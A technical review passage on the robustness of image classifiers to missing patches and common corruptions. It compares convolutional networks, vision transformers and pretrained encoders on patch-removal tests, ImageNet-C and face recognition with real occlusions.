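If convolution itself were the cause, a newer convolutional network should fail too. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, a study they have since revised, repeated the random test with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows several features from transformers. They also varied the size of the blanked squares. The letters T, S and B stand for the tiny, small and base versions of each network. These are the accuracies with half of the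 image removed:

| Blanked squares (pixels) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-T | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 2.4% | 70.1% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.6% | 23.9% | 58.1% | 40.0% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.5% | 5.2% | 35.0% | 15.2% | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 1 × 1 | 11.9% | 26.1% | 47.3% | 43.3% | 18.8% | 31.1% |

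The original table's heading describes a range from 10% to 90% removed, which needs nine rows, but the table has ten rows of results for each square size. The first row is almost identical for every size, so it must be the case with nothing removed, and the 50% results are in the sixth row.

The clean accuracies are also surprisingly high. Swin-T, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B all score about 97% in the patch tests, but Malik and colleagues list 81% to 84% for them on the full ImageNet validation set. The patch tests used 5,000 images, presumably ones that networks tend to classify correctly, so the scores are closer to retained accuracy on easy photographs than to ordinary ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B keeps 91% of its clean accuracy with half of the 16 × 16 squares removed, close to the 92% that DeiT-B kept in Naseer and colleagues' test.

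With 16 × 16 squares, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B score almost the same. ConvNeXt-T scores 70.1% and ResNet-50 scores 2.4%, although they are similar in size, with 29 million and 26 million parameters. A fully convolutional network can therefore recognise most of these images with half of each one missing, so convolution alone does not explain ResNet-50's low score. Attention may still help, since both Swin networks score higher than ConvNeXt-B.

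ConvNeXt-B also did better than ViT-B when Malik and colleagues removed salient patches, scoring 92.6% to 85.3% at the 50% setting. ResNet-50 scored 44.8%, far more than it did with half of the squares removed at random, presumably because half of the foreground information occupies much less than half of the image.

Accuracy varies enough within a family to warrant caution about small gaps between families. With half of the 16 × 16 squares removed, VMamba, which scans the patches in sequence instead of using attention, scored 86.5% in its tiny version but 78.4% in its small version. ConvNeXt-S scored 74.4%, more than 14 points below ConvNeXt-B, although their clean accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. One trained network of each kind isn't enough to establish a ranking to within a few points.

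### Mask size and token size

When the blanked squares shrink from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 pixels but cover the same total area, ViT-B loses 49 points. ConvNeXt-B loses 31 points and overtakes it. The likely reason is how the squares line up with ViT-B's tokens.

When the blanked squares match ViT-B's 16 × 16 tokens, each token is either intact or blank, and attention can concentrate on the intact half. With 8 × 8 squares, each token contains four squares. The chance that none of the four is blanked is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so only about 12 of the 196 tokens are intact. Another 6% are entirely blank, and the remaining 88% mix real content with black squares and false edges. With 4 × 4 squares, each token contains 16 squares, and only about 0.3% of images have even one intact token.

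Swin starts with smaller tokens of 4 × 4 pixels and merges them in groups of four, first into 8 × 8 regions and then into 16 × 16 ones. An 8 × 8 blank square lines up with both the original tokens and the first merged ones, which helps explain why Swin-T loses only 6 points. A 4 × 4 square lines up only with the original tokens, and Swin-T's accuracy drops to 41.6%. Single blank pixels damage practically every token from the start, and Swin-T scores 18.8%, lower than ConvNeXt-T.

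Alignment is only part of the explanation. ConvNeXt-T also starts by cutting the image into 4 × 4 squares, but it scores 23.9% when 8 × 8 squares are removed, compared with 85.4% for Swin-T. ConvNeXt's later filters combine blank and visible neighbours in fixed proportions, so blank tokens soon affect the intact ones beside them.

Accuracy does not always fall as the squares get smaller. ViT-B scores 15.2% with 4 × 4 squares but 43.3% with single pixels. When half the pixels are black at random, every small region keeps about half its pixels, so a darker, speckled version of the whole picture survives. Squares of 4 × 4 pixels leave larger holes and add longer false edges.

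Naseer and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and repeated their test with other grids. Transformers did best when the blanked squares were whole multiples of the token size, such as 32 × 32 pixels. With squares of 56 × 56 pixels, their advantage over convolutional networks shrank considerably, probably because squares that large can hide the whole object. When the researchers shifted the mask slightly so that no square lined up with a token, the transformers still beat ResNet-50, but ViT-L's accuracy fell significantly.

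They conclude that the grid exaggerates the transformers' advantage over ResNet-50 but does not create it. Malik and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since ViT-B beats ResNet-50 at all four square sizes. How ViT-B compares with ConvNeXt-B, however, depends on the grid. A test that uses only 16 × 16 squares favours ViT-B most, so a fair comparison needs at least one mask that is independent of every network's token grid.

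In another of Malik and colleagues' tests, the share of blank pixels within each patch rose gradually from one side of the image to the other. ConvNeXt and VMamba did well and the plain vision transformers did poorly, as one would expect if such transformers handle partly damaged tokens badly.

### Architecture or training

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are about the same size, but Naseer and colleagues list DeiT among the networks trained with augmentation and ResNet-50 among those trained without it. Augmentation alters the training images, for example by erasing a rectangle or replacing it with part of another photograph. This exposes a network to missing regions during training, so the two networks differ in training as well as architecture.

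Transformers still handle missing patches better than convolutional networks when the models are more closely matched. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S without augmentation on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs have been repainted so that texture no longer identifies the object. It tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. Jain and colleagues also matched the training of ResNet-50 and ViT-S, and found less missingness bias in ViT-S.

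In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without augmentation that removes patches and with and without masked pretraining. In masked pretraining, a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images. They then removed 16 × 16 squares at random and averaged the accuracy over five runs. Augmentation and masked pretraining each made both networks much more robust, and masked pretraining helped more. ViT-S remained more robust than ResNet-50.

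Both training and architecture therefore affect how well a network handles missing patches. ResNet-50 failed almost completely in 2021 because it combined an older design with training that had not prepared it for them, so its score is a poor estimate of what convolutional networks can do.

### What masked pretraining may teach

Li and colleagues suggest that masked pretraining teaches a network to combine evidence from a moderate number of patches. They measure how much two patches, i and j, contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. If f(S) is the network's score when only the patches in S are visible, the interaction is the average of

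f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

over random sets S of a given size. Suppose the score for "fox" is 0.2 with the patches in S alone, 0.3 after adding either an ear or a muzzle, and 0.7 after adding both. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the network recognises the pair as more than two separate clues.

Without pretraining, ViT-S's interactions were strongest when fewer than 5% of the other patches were visible. Masked pretraining strengthened those in the range from 5% to 50%, and the effect on ResNet-50 was similar. This is a reasonable explanation for why the networks still work when patches are missing, but it is only a correlation. A simpler explanation is that hiding patches during pretraining makes the training images more like the test images. Li and colleagues hid 60% of each image in their main pretraining runs, which is more than is hidden in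 a test with half of the squares missing.

Convolutional networks need some adjustment to benefit from masked pretraining, because masking at the first layer disrupts the local patterns their filters depend on. Li and colleagues therefore fill the hidden squares with the mean colour and add the learned marker for "hidden" at a later layer. With this change, their method made both ResNet-50 and ViT-S more robust than an earlier masked-pretraining method did.

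### Patch Mixing

In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) tried to give ConvNeXt the transformers' tolerance through training. Patch Mixing divides a training image into a 7 × 7 grid, replaces some squares with squares from another training image, and mixes the labels in proportion. If 10 of the 49 squares in a picture of a cat come from a picture of a boat, the label becomes about 80% cat and 20% boat. During training, the program chose at random between Patch Mixing and two established ways of blending images. Lee and colleagues turned off random erasing because combining it with Patch Mixing removed too much information.

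Lee and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with Swin networks that had the same size, the same amount of computation and nearly the same clean accuracy, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between ResNet-50 and DeiT. When they replaced squares of the test images with squares from other images, the original ConvNeXt lost accuracy much faster than Swin. After training with Patch Mixing, ConvNeXt matched the original Swin. It also improved on images with blank squares. Swin changed little, which they take as a sign that transformers already have the ability that Patch Mixing teaches.

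The improvement is much smaller when the damage looks different from the damage used in training. Lee and colleagues also pasted cut-out objects, such as drones, skateboards and popcorn, over ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean | 10% covered | 20% covered | 30% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 63.2% | 41.1% | 38.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, Patch Mixing | 82.1% | 64.2% | 42.5% | 40.1% |
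| Swin-T | 81.2% | 68.0% | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Swin-T, Patch Mixing | 81.3% | 68.5% | 52.9% | 50.1% |

Averaged over the three levels, ConvNeXt-T is 8.9 points behind Swin-T without Patch Mixing, which recovers only 1.3 of those points. For the small versions, it recovers 0.7 of 11.0 points. Differences this small could also come from the random seed, as they did for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C. Patch Mixing trains ConvNeXt to ignore foreign squares, but little of that benefit carries over to objects with irregular outlines. The remaining gap is some of the better evidence that Swin's architecture provides a benefit that this kind of training doesn't replace.

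Lee and colleagues also mapped which parts of a mixed image supported the network's answer by hiding random regions many times and recording the effect on its scores. In the original ConvNeXt, the important areas extended beyond the real object into neighbouring foreign squares. The total importance of the foreign squares fell from 0.0201 to 0.0194 after Patch Mixing, compared with 0.0196 for Swin. This drop is consistent with their argument, but it is tiny and based on 500 images.

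### Adversarial patches

Researchers have found that vision transformers can be more robust than comparable ResNets to naturally corrupted patches but more vulnerable to adversarial patches, whose contents an attacker optimises. One plausible reason is that attention can give little weight to an empty patch, but an attacker can design a patch that receives a lot of it.

The result depends on the attack. Naseer and colleagues optimised a single patch to cause errors across images, and their transformers resisted it better than the convolutional network did. An attacker who designs a new patch for each image has more freedom.

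Malik and colleagues' results show that robustness to removed patches need not come with robustness to small changes in every pixel. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, in the direction that most increased each network's error. Swin-T scored 28.9% and ResNet-50 scored 30.5%, although Swin-T had led ResNet-50 by almost 89 points with half of the 16 × 16 squares removed. ViT-B scored 24.2%. A stronger version of the attack, with 20 steps instead of one, reduced almost every network's score to near zero.

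### Encoders tested in 2026

Recent work has moved from networks trained directly on labels to encoders that first learn from unlabelled images. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) tested a ViT-B masked autoencoder. The model first learned to reconstruct photographs from a quarter of their patches and was then trained on ImageNet labels. The researchers ranked each image's patches by tracing attention through all the layers, then hid the most attended patches first.

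Accuracy stayed high with half of the patches hidden, dropped sharply once more than 60% were hidden, and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden. The cosine similarity between the features of the damaged and undamaged images, where 1 means the same direction, followed a similar pattern. It was 0.85 with 50% hidden and 0.67 with 90% hidden. The network evidently doesn't depend on a few particular patches.

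The 60.8% isn't comparable with DeiT-B's 37% with 90% of patches removed at random, because Shrivastava and colleagues used a selection of ImageNet classes with 50 images each, while Naseer and colleagues used the whole validation set. If the selection is the ten classes that Shrivastava and colleagues chose for their other analyses, the standard error is about 2 points, and the choice of classes could shift the accuracy by much more than that. Shrivastava and colleagues also didn't test an ordinary ViT-B in the same way, so it's unclear how much of the tolerance to missing patches comes from masked pretraining.

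Longer-range attention is a possible mechanism. In an ordinary vision transformer, many early attention heads attend mainly to nearby patches. In the masked autoencoder, attention reached an average of 80 to 120 pixels in every layer. Only a quarter of the patches were visible during pretraining, so nearby evidence was often missing and the network had to use more distant patches.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *CODI* because they changed the training but kept the architecture. They start from DINOv2, which trains vision transformers without labels by having a student network learn to match a teacher network's outputs, both for the whole image and for hidden patches. They found that the token summarising the whole image attends mostly to a few distinctive patches, such as an animal's eyes and mouth. The training signal each patch receives through this token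 is proportional to the attention it gets, so a patch with 1% of the attention gets a tenth of the signal of one with 10%.

CODI gives every hidden patch some information about the whole image, however little attention that patch receives. The target for each hidden patch becomes 90% the teacher's output for that patch and 10% the teacher's output for the whole image.

Dai and colleagues tested the frozen encoders with nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features. This method trains no classifier, so its accuracy depends more directly on the representation than a probe's does. When they hid 0% to 90% of the patches at random, CODI beat DINOv2 at every level, and its lead grew as more patches were hidden. CODI also led when they hid the most attended patches first.

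The small versions of the two encoders score almost the same on undamaged images, at 77.1% and 76.9%. Architecture and token size can't explain the growing gap between them, because both encoders use the same ones. This is good evidence that training alone can change how a transformer copes with missing patches.

For larger encoders trained on far more data, Dai and colleagues list scores only on undamaged images. DINOv3 scores 85.3% and SigLIP2, which learns from captioned images as CLIP does, scores 84.1%, while the large version of CODI scores 81.2%. These scores don't show which encoder would perform best with patches missing. Van Woerden and colleagues' snow test of CLIP networks helps little either, because it used small scattered dots, and rankings can change with the size of the missing squares.

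## Corruption benchmarks for deep networks

Most studies of deep networks report a score on a fixed collection of corrupted photographs instead of running a sweep of their own. The usual collection is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by corrupting ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (random variation caused by light arriving in discrete units) and impulse noise
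- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. They also supply four extra corruption types for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

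### Corruption error

The corruption error (CE) for type c compares a network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ R(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the network's error rate at severity s, R(s, c) is AlexNet's, and both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

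The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, E₀ or R₀:

Relative CE(c) = Σ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σ (R(s, c) − R₀)

A network can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. In this invented example there is only one type of corruption:

| | Clean error | Error at severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 350 |
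| New network | 20% | 35%, 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% | 275 |

The new network's CE is 275/350 = 79%, a clear improvement on the reference, but its relative CE is (275 − 100)/(350 − 200) = 117%, which is worse. Although the new network makes fewer errors at every severity, its advantage in error rate shrinks from 20 percentage points on clean images to 15 on corrupted ones.

ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

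That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the absolute drop in accuracy. Their figures imply that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%. The drops of 35 and 37 points are similar, but ResNet-50 retains 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet retains 37%. The relative score also penalizes accurate networks when a corruption is very severe. If both networks got every corrupted image wrong, ResNet-50's relative CE would be 76.1/56.5 = 135%, because it had more accuracy to lose.

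Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruption types different weights. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error changes the CE by 1.8 points for brightness and by 1.1 points for impulse noise.

The mCE still measures more than clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% compared with 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

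### ImageNet-C and damage sweeps

| | Pixel or block sweep | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Damage level, usually for one kind of damage | Type of corruption and its severity |
| Levels | Often five to ten, evenly spaced | Five, with no common scale across types |
| Training images | Clean or damaged, depending on the study | Free of the benchmark's corruptions |
| Repeats | Often new splits, masks or both | None, since the files are fixed |
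| Score | Accuracy at each level, or a summary of the curve | Error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over types |

Fixed image files let two laboratories test on identical images, and using 50,000 images per condition makes the sampling error very small. But a score from one trained network doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The severities are harder to interpret than a damage level, because severity 3 does not mean the same thing for every type of corruption. For example, in *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image representations, Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy with CLIP starting at severity 3, while shot noise does so starting at severity 4. The study leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

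Impulse noise is the closest of the 15 types to random pixel corruption. It is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and can be caused by bit errors. With the settings in YAMLE's copy of the code, which corrupts the colour channels separately, it affects about 9%, 17%, 25%, 43% and 61% of pixels at the five severities. Because three of the five levels are at or below about 25%, the average gives more weight to light damage than a sweep from 0% to 90% would. ResNet-50 still gets about 77% of these images wrong on average.

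None of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types is a block occlusion. Snow and frost hide parts of the picture, and spatter can imitate mud on a lens, but the benchmark doesn't specify how much of each image they cover. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) lists occlusions, translations and rotations as missing from ImageNet-C and introduces another benchmark partly for that reason. A good mCE therefore isn't direct evidence that a network can recognise a half-hidden object.

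### Training on one noise and testing on another

The lack of block occlusion would matter less if robustness to one kind of damage carried over to others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that it may not carry over even between two kinds of noise. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a version of ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion.

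Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, but the uniform noise in this test shifts every pixel by a limited amount, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels intact.

Training networks on many distortions didn't make them robust to a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight types of image each, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on every type used in their training but scored only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

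For the human comparison, observers saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing, and then chose one of the 16 categories. They were much more accurate under uniform noise than three networks trained on ordinary photographs. One of those networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture with strong uniform noise as a bottle. This suggests that the noise itself biased the network's predictions, as black patches did in the tests of missingness bias.

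However, Geirhos and colleagues didn't test human observers on salt-and-pepper noise. They relied on informal comparisons to suggest that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise. That is plausible, but the experiment measured the failure to transfer only in networks.

Training with one type of noise can improve accuracy on others. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, with Gaussian noise of varying strength. Its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 38.0% to 66.4%, almost as high as its 67.5% on Gaussian noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* also reports that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalises surprisingly well to unseen corruptions.

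Noise strength may explain part of the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of pixels with salt-and-pepper noise, while ImageNet-C's impulse noise replaces at most 27% of the colour values.

Protecting a network against noise can also make it perform worse on other corruptions. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network lost 6 points on both fog and contrast changes. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised the images with a standard program before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the program also removed fine detail from images that contained no noise.

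### JPEG compression changes the noise

ImageNet-C's distributed files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues tested Inception v3 both on these files and on images corrupted in memory, without compression. These are its accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

| Training | Images | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
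|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In memory | 40.3% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary | JPEG files | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| With Gaussian noise | In memory | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | JPEG files | 40.3% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

In this study, the noise-trained network's score under the most severe Gaussian noise fell from 57% in memory to 10% on the JPEG files. The ordinary network lost only about 4 points on each kind of noise, so compression matters most when a network has trained on similar noise without compression.

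The table also weakens the evidence that training on Gaussian noise helps with impulse noise. The gain is 28 points on images kept in memory but only 3 points on the JPEG files. The noise-trained network seems to have learned to handle the exact pattern of independent pixel errors, which compression disturbs. The JPEG scores fit Geirhos and colleagues' result better than the uncompressed scores do.

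Compression may not be the only difference between the two sets of images. The ordinary network also fell from 40.3% to 31.1% on defocus blur, although light compression should barely change a smooth, blurred picture. A difference in image size or preparation could have contributed.

The instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces recommend the stored JPEG files for consistency, but the right version may depend on the purpose of the test. The JPEG files suit a system whose camera compresses its pictures, while the in-memory version suits a study of one precisely defined noise. Scores from the two versions shouldn't appear in the same table, especially if some of the networks were trained with noise.

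### Training that resembles the test

Researchers can follow the rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and still train on something very similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays handled motion blur much better than a network trained on clean images, but changing the colours of the training images didn't help.

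To measure this similarity, they describe each image change t by f(t), the average shift it causes in a network's last hidden layer. The distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

where a runs over random samples of the augmentation and the mean runs over samples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a few relevant examples may be enough. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise with motion blur during training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

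They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. Smaller distances were associated with lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. The experiment used 32 × 32 images, however, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, that corruption tests on images that small did not predict robustness on larger ones.

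Mintun and colleagues' next test, ImageNet-C̄ (ImageNet-C-bar), this time used full-size photographs. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, setting the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same average error on both benchmarks. One of the ten corruptions, checkerboard, is the closest to an occlusion test because it hides parts of the image in a regular pattern. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates, so lower is better.

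| Training augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Checkerboard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cropping and flipping | 58.1% | 57.7% | 49.4% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of colour and geometric changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet (repainted photographs) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.1% |
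| ANT (noise learned by an adversary) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 56.9% |
| DeepAugment (changes made inside another network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% |

Patch Gaussian reduced error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix reduced it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new corruptions. Five other robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error on the new set, so it isn't simply harder. Much, but not all, of the progress that augmentation brought on ImageNet-C therefore seems specific to corruptions of that kind.

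Newer results show a similar pattern. When Yang and colleagues added their filter-copying technique to a network trained with AugMix, its mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. The rise is small enough to be due to the random seed, but the improvement on ImageNet-C did not appear to carry over. The technique did help an ordinary VGG19, an older convolutional network, on both sets.

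### Scores of large pretrained encoders

Yang and colleagues list an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 with its original training, 66.5 for ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base with a modern recipe. Augmentation can bring ResNet-50 to the same level as ConvNeXt-base: the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists it at 53.6 with DeepAugment and AugMix.

Encoders trained on much larger collections do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) compares frozen encoders by training a linear classifier on each with clean ImageNet photographs:

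| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

The results table doesn't label the ImageNet-C column as mCE or plain error, but DINOv3's error is far lower than ResNet-50's on either scale. Image size accounts for some of the difference, since these encoders received images of 448 × 448 or 512 × 512 pixels and the ResNet-50 leaderboard uses 224 × 224. The encoders' clean accuracy is a poor guide to their ranking on ImageNet-C. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but scores more than 10 points worse on corrupted ones.

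Pretraining on more images improves corruption robustness even without a new architecture. Hendrycks (2021) reports that pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 65.8, while its clean error fell by only 1.5 points.

When a network pretrained on a large set of web pictures does well on ImageNet-C, it's hard to tell how much of the result is robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Web pictures include blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed ones, so the pretraining set probably contains many of ImageNet-C's corruptions, even if nobody broke the benchmark's rule by adding them deliberately. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) discusses the same difficulty with networks pretrained on Instagram pictures and tested on artistic versions of ImageNet's categories. Instagram has plenty of art, so without examining the training images,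 the study could not establish whether the test was new to those networks.

Self-supervised training can add a second kind of overlap, because many such methods teach a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image. In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) penalise differences between these outputs directly, and their representation did better on ImageNet-C than competing ones. If the alterations resemble the test corruptions, Mintun and colleagues' concern also applies.

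Overlap between training images and test corruptions is an advantage for someone choosing an encoder for blurry or compressed photographs, since the encoder has learned to handle them. It is a problem when researchers use the score to predict performance under a new kind of damage. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark intended to be unfamiliar to web-scale models. It uses altered ImageNet validation images that people filtered by hand to ensure correct labels.

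### Rankings under patch removal and on ImageNet-C

ResNet-50 does badly in both kinds of test, and ConvNeXt-base does much better in both. Among stronger networks, the rankings agree less.

Malik and colleagues ran both tests on Swin, ConvNeXt and state space models, the family that includes VMamba. The state space models had the smallest average drop in accuracy across ImageNet-C's corruptions, which include noise and blur. When squares of 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 pixels were removed at random, each Swin network scored higher than the state space models of the same size at every level from 10% to 90%. These results suggest that Swin handles missing squares better, although Malik and colleagues credit the state space models with the highest overall robustness to random patch removal.

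This comparison is limited because a family's average drop can hide differences between its members, and because the patch test started from images that nearly every network classified correctly. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so it's unclear which of these changes the ranking.

Mintun and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by keeping the architecture fixed. Across the eight ways of training ResNet-50, the rank correlation between error on ImageNet-C and error on checkerboard is −0.5. With only eight methods, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that improving on ImageNet-C also improves performance on hidden regions. ANT reduced ImageNet-C error by 9.3 points and increased checkerboard error by 7.5. AutoAugment had the smallest benefit on ImageNet-C and the largest on checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues suggest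 that it helps on checkerboard because its geometric changes leave empty areas in the training images, much like checkerboard's hidden squares.

A network that tolerates hidden squares may still do poorly on other patterns. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of vision transformers that reduce their number of tokens to save computation, includes results for DeiT-S on ImageNet-C-bar. The model scored about 63% on the most severe checkerboard images, which have hidden squares, but only 19% on images corrupted with inverse sparkles.

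## Whether artificial damage predicts performance under real occlusion

Wright and colleagues tested SRC and least squares on AR photographs of people in sunglasses and scarves, and on Extended Yale B faces with artificial blocks. Sunglasses hide about 20% to 30% of an AR face and scarves about 40% to 50%, so the table compares accuracy on AR with accuracy at those block sizes. The last row shows results for the Markov random field method of Zhou and colleagues, which uses the fact that occluded pixels tend to be neighbours.

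| Method | Blocks, 20–30% | Real sunglasses | Blocks, 40–50% | Real scarves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC | 98.5–99.8% | 87% | 65.3–90.3% | 59.5% |
| Least squares | 87.4–95.4% | 59.5% | 60.9–76.8% | 85% |
| Least squares with boxes | 92.7–97.8% | 83% | 66.2–82.6% | 82.5% |
| Markov random field | 100% | 99–100% | 100% | 97–97.5% |

The block curves correctly predicted that SRC would do much worse with scarves than with sunglasses, and that the Markov random field method would handle both. For the other three methods, the curves overestimated accuracy with sunglasses by roughly 10 points or more. They also wrongly predicted that plain least squares would do worse with scarves, which cover more of the face. Its accuracy was 25.5 points higher with scarves than with sunglasses.

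Sunglasses always hide the eyes, which a random block often misses, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because SRC also had the eyes hidden and still did worse with scarves. The result also depends on the set-up. When Wright and colleagues repeated the test at 165 × 120 pixels instead of 80 × 60, with five training photographs per person instead of about eight, least squares averaged 67% with sunglasses and 64% with scarves. SRC averaged 84% and 66%. Both methods did worse here with the larger occluder, as the block curves predict.

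The two image sets differ in more than their occluders. Wright and colleagues note that AR has few lighting conditions and imperfect alignment, and either could break the linear model behind these methods. AR also has 100 people to choose from instead of 38. Pasting blocks onto the undisguised AR faces would have shown how much of the gap came from the sunglasses and scarves.

The Markov random field method could treat a dark scarf as a very faint copy of somebody's face, and then label the visible part of the real face as the occlusion. A picture of a baboon probably wouldn't have exposed this failure. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for such faint solutions in this test, so the 97% result was obtained with a correction made for scarves.

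### Faces outside the laboratory

Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with a faster version of SRC on 855 photographs of 116 people, taken indoors and outdoors. The training set had 38 photographs of each person under different lighting.

| Test photographs | Number | Markov random field | SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covering the face | 354 | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 118 | 90.9% | 98.3% |
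| Sunglasses | 126 | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| Hats | 40 | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Other disguises | 217 | 43.6% | 37.8% |

The Markov random field method does better than SRC on the three heavily occluded groups, though its lead with hats is only six photographs. On uncovered faces it scores 8 points lower than SRC, perhaps because it discards parts of the face that differ from the training images only in lighting or pose. The block test did not reveal this weakness, since the method identified every face at every level of occlusion from 10% to 60%.

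Both methods have an overall accuracy of about 76% when the groups are weighted by size. In a collection containing only uncovered faces and faces with sunglasses, the Markov random field method would be more accurate if more than about a third of the people wore sunglasses. Zhou and colleagues note that changing the strength of the neighbour rule would alter this trade-off, but they used a single setting throughout.

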